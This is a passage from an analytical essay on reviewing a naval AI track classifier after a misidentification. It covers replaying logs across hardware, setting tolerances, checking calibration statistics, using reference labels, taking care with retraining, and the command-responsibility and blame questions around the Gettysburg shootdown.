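One possible cause is missing state, which is any value that affected the result but is absent from the recorded inputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on different graphics processors. One model's standard prompt included the date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. This produced an apparent disagreement of up to 37.6% between processors in cases that otherwise showed none.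 In a track classifier, the alert state or a value carried over from an earlier second could have the same effect.

Software around the classifier may also have changed. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* describes a 2020 experiment that ran the same photographs through an image classifier on five phones. Two phones gave different results from the other three because they decoded the JPEG files into different pixels. The differences disappeared with PNG files. A log should therefore keep the original file and the decoded pixels that entered the network, or at least a hash of those pixels.

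If a supplier has updated the model and discarded the old version, retraining will not reliably reproduce it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a 2.9% difference in accuracy between repeats of the same training run on different platforms. The archive therefore needs to include the trained weights, not just the training data and instructions.

Hardware can change the result even when the software and inputs are identical. Processors round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 is 1.00 if added from left to right, but 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 75 computers ran the same build of an image classifier and fell into as many as 26 groups with different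 outputs.

These differences are usually tiny. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), a network's top score for one photograph was 0.56762594 on one machine and 0.56761914 on another. A gap of 0.000007 could change a label only if the score was almost exactly at a threshold or two classes were almost tied.

The simplest remedy is to keep a spare of every type of processor in service. If no spare is left, *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to reproduce a graphics processor's results on an ordinary processor. Cooper and colleagues say this is about ten times slower, which hardly matters when an inquiry concerns one label. Proof-of-concept tests in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) suggest that the pattern of rounding may help identify the processor if the log does not record it.

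Designers can also prevent the problem by having the network add numbers in a set order. When Cooper and colleagues did this, seven test calculations gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors. With an existing method, none of the seven matched on all three. Their code covers only the network's linear layers, though these account for most of the arithmetic. Designers can instead use 8-bit whole numbers, whose sums do not depend on order. The INT8 paper proposes this for small ARM processors, but converting a network to 8 bits can change its scores, so engineers have to test its accuracy again.

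### Setting a tolerance

*DiFR* (2025) explains that an exact match is a fair test only if the replay uses the same model, software and device, and the software always calculates in the same order. A replay on the ship's type of processor that meets these conditions should reproduce every digit.

For other hardware, engineers can measure how much honest results differ. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, ran 50 inputs for each model on several types of graphics processor and recorded the differences after every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. They set the tolerances at three times the largest differences. These tolerances produced no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs for each of three models, including an image classifier. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 false alarms in 10,000 replays.

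A programme could do the same with recorded tracks on its own processors. If the largest difference in a score was 0.00002, the tolerance would be 0.00006. A replay that gave 0.4803 for a logged score of 0.4800 would then fail, even though the label was the same. If the tolerance were 0.01, chosen because it looks small, the replay would pass and the engineer might never notice that the archive held the wrong model version.

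Occasionally the replayed label differs from the logged one even though the scores agree within tolerance. Suppose the threshold is 0.45, the logged score is 0.45003 and the replayed score is 0.44998. The replay supports the log, and the reviewer should report that rounding alone could have decided the label.

When a replay fails, Yao and colleagues divide the calculation into blocks, find the first block with a result outside the tolerance, and repeat the process within that block until one operation remains. This requires intermediate results from both the original run and the replay. A ship could store those from the original run for tracks under engagement, or engineers could regenerate them later if they still had the original type of processor.

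### Checking scores across many engagements

A replay can confirm that a classifier gave a score of 0.90, but engineers need many tracks to find out whether 0.90 means what it should. Suppose they collect 1,000 tracks labelled at 90% confidence and find that 820 labels were right. The standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. The 8-point gap is 6.6 standard errors, far too large to be plausible as chance. The scores are overconfident.

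This calculation treats the tracks as independent, but the same airliner may have flown past every day. If the tracks come in groups of 20 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 tracks carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. The gap is then only 2.5 standard errors. That is still good evidence of overconfidence, but engineers should collect more varied tracks before deciding how much to correct for it.

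They should also repeat the check for each object type, viewing angle and weather condition. A classifier that was right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in haze could pass an overall test at 90% if about six-sevenths of the tracks were recorded in clear weather.

### Uncertain truth and selected cases

Someone also has to establish a reference label for what each object really was. This label may come from flight plans, recovered wreckage or pilots' reports, all of which can be wrong. If there are two classes and the classifier's mistakes are independent of the reference's, a classifier that is right 90% of the time will agree with a reference that is wrong 5% of the time in 86% of cases (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Errors in the reference would then explain half the 8-point gap. The reference would have to be wrong 10% of the time to explain all of it.

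The classifier can look better than it is if the analyst's errors are not independent of its own. If an analyst records an aircraft as a fighter because the software labelled it one, the software will appear correct whether or not it was.

Unresolved tracks should stay in the count. If the engineers had started with 1,200 tracks and never identified 200 of them, accuracy would be 85% if all 200 labels were right and 68% if all were wrong. Both figures are below 90%, so the finding of overconfidence would still hold.

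Choosing cases by their outcome can also mislead reviewers about the cause of a mistake. Suppose camera images more than 30 seconds old were involved in eight of ten mistaken engagements, but also in 800 of 1,000 correct labels. Reviewers who looked only at the mistakes could blame the old images, even though they were just as common among the correct labels. A review therefore needs to compare mistakes with ordinary successes and with near misses, such as the third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on.

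Reviewers can examine every engagement and a random sample of other tracks, provided they weight the results. Suppose they find six wrong labels among 20 engagements and two among 100 tracks sampled from the other 10,000. Each sampled track represents 100, so the estimated error rate is (6 + 200) / 10,020, or 2.1%. Without weighting, it would be 8 / 120, or 6.7%. Two sampled errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the reviewers should enlarge the sample before comparing classifier versions.

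### From findings to changes

If labels with a score of 0.90 are right 82% of the time, engineers can correct the score to 0.82. Those labels would then fail a rule that requires at least 0.85. The engineers should test the correction on tracks they did not use to calculate it. They should also replay past engagements to count the friendly aircraft the correction would have protected and the real threats the system would have missed or labelled later because of it. A commander, not the engineers alone, should decide whether the added protection is worth the missed and late labels.

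Training data need more care, because a classifier can learn its own mistakes. If engineers add the 1,000 tracks to the training set with the software's labels, they will teach the next version 180 wrong answers. Operators' acceptance of those labels is not proof either, since operators may simply have trusted the software. Several precautions reduce the risk:

- Engineers add a track only when evidence independent of the classifier establishes what the object was.
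- The training set records who or what supplied each label and the evidence for it.
- Engineers keep some independently identified tracks out of training permanently and test every new version on them.
- They include correct labels as well as errors, in realistic proportions, so that the new version does not start treating airliners as more common than they are.

These precautions may leave difficult aircraft out of the training set, because clear, cooperative aircraft are the easiest to identify independently. Engineers can fill some of that gap with planned flights by known aircraft at awkward angles and in bad weather.

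Some findings call for changes to equipment and crew training instead. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the US Navy spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, according to The War Zone. The cruiser had operated with its carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, a problem that no classifier update could fix. The investigating admiral also recommended sending the report to dozens of units, according to Military Times. The Navy could test whether these changes worked by giving crews replays of the event, with details altered so that they could not answer from memory.

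### Iterative assessment

Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, proposes making this kind of learning a continuous part of using military AI. Legal reviews of a weapon would remain provisional after it entered service, and reviewers would revise them as new data arrived. Meanwhile, commanders would monitor the results of each operation and respond to emerging risks before the slower legal review finished.

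Kwik uses an imaginary drone to show why units need to share reports of mistakes. The drone mistakes civilians for targets when it sees the pattern of their traditional clothing from a certain angle. Several platoons each see a mistake and dismiss it as an accident, but shared reports would have revealed that it was recurring. He also favours designing systems to log every input with its output, and notes that US Army doctrine already calls for learning from near misses.

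Many rules require a new review when a system or its surroundings change. In Kwik's example neither has changed, but people now know about the fault. The same can happen with a track classifier, because a frozen model can contain an error for years before a particular aircraft appears at an angle that reveals it. Evidence of a serious error should therefore trigger a review even if the software version is the same.

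Kwik thinks commanders should assume the broadest plausible explanation until engineers find the cause. In his example, they might stop using the drone or keep it away from local civilians, but avoiding only people in visibly patterned clothes would rely on an untested guess. The same caution could be dangerous on a warship if the classifier is also the crew's best defence against missiles. If tests supported the distinction, a commander might instead stop using its labels for slow, high aircraft but keep using them for fast, low ones.

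Kwik presents iterative assessment as best practice, not existing law. He acknowledges that it requires staff, communications and time, and that tracking civilian harm may divert resources from other operations. He also cites criticism that US after-action data are often incomplete and rarely cover effects on civilians. His examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate how the process could work but don't measure how much harm it would prevent.

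### What a log contributes to a legal inquiry

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Commanders also answer for their own decisions. An honest mistake about an aircraft's identity is usually not a war crime, so the outcome of an inquiry may depend on what precautions were reasonable.

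The law judges a decision by the information reasonably available at the time. Investigators should therefore keep two timelines, one of what each person could have known before firing and another of what analysts found later. If a replay reveals a bad threshold, that finding belongs in the second timeline, unless somebody had already warned the commander about the threshold.

| Legal question | What the log can show | What remains for the inquiry |
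|---|---|---|
| What did the commander know? | The values on the screen and the reports delivered | Whether the commander saw and understood them |
| Was the error foreseeable? | Earlier errors and who received reports of them | Whether those warnings were clear enough |
| Was there time to check? | The times of the label, warnings and order | What a reasonable commander would have done |
| Did the commander respond to known faults? | Changes to settings, orders and training | Whether those measures were adequate |

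Kwik argues that a decision-maker who did not know of a risk lacks the guilty mind that criminal liability requires, even if the risk was technically knowable. Once reports have made the risk known, continuing to use the system without precautions may be unreasonable. A log can therefore help clear one commander and provide evidence against another who received the same label a month later, if the reports came out in between.

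The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its observations in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, insists that people must make the legal judgements and that responsibility cannot pass to software. It argues that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information, and worries that a person who merely approves a recommendation becomes a "rubber stamp". It wants users to be able to challenge an output, check it against another source and have enough time to deliberate. A log can show whether another source was available and how long the person had, so reviewers can test some of these concerns.

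The ICRC's concerns cover many kinds of decision support, from choosing targets to detaining people. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. The ICRC's call for more time suits a planned strike better than defence against a fast missile. In missile defence, commanders have to do most of the deliberation beforehand, when they set the thresholds and decide when the crew may rely on a label.

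The ICRC also says that the way people interact with these systems can make individual criminal responsibility hard to enforce. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that people without privileged access have difficulty identifying an AI system's precise role in a particular use of force. A court that receives only the final label and an officer's approval may give the officer too much of the responsibility, because it cannot see the choices that engineers and planners made.

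### Blame and false authority

Operators have good reason to fear that a log will shift blame onto them. It can record their clicks to the millisecond, while the decision to postpone a repair may be in an email outside the log. The Gettysburg investigation faulted the captain's decision but also found that action at multiple levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose. The captain lost his command, and the Navy said it had held everyone involved accountable. It did not disclose the penalties, so outsiders cannot judge whether it distributed responsibility fairly.

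A review can reduce this bias by tracing every error to the people who could have prevented it. If an operator accepted a wrong label, the investigators should also ask who approved the threshold, who tested the model, who knew about any failed sensor and who decided how many tracks one person would watch. Those decisions need records too. Operators should be able to respond to the findings before the investigators finalize them.

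A detailed log can also make a poor decision look careful. Ten approvals and a page of scores may all depend on one old photograph. If replaying the logged data produces the same label, that shows only that the software is consistent, and the label may still be wrong. Investigators should therefore count independent sources of evidence rather than entries or signatures. They could also show experienced operators the evidence available at the time, without the label or the outcome, and ask what they would have done. If most would have waited or asked for another source, a complete log does not justify the decision to fire.
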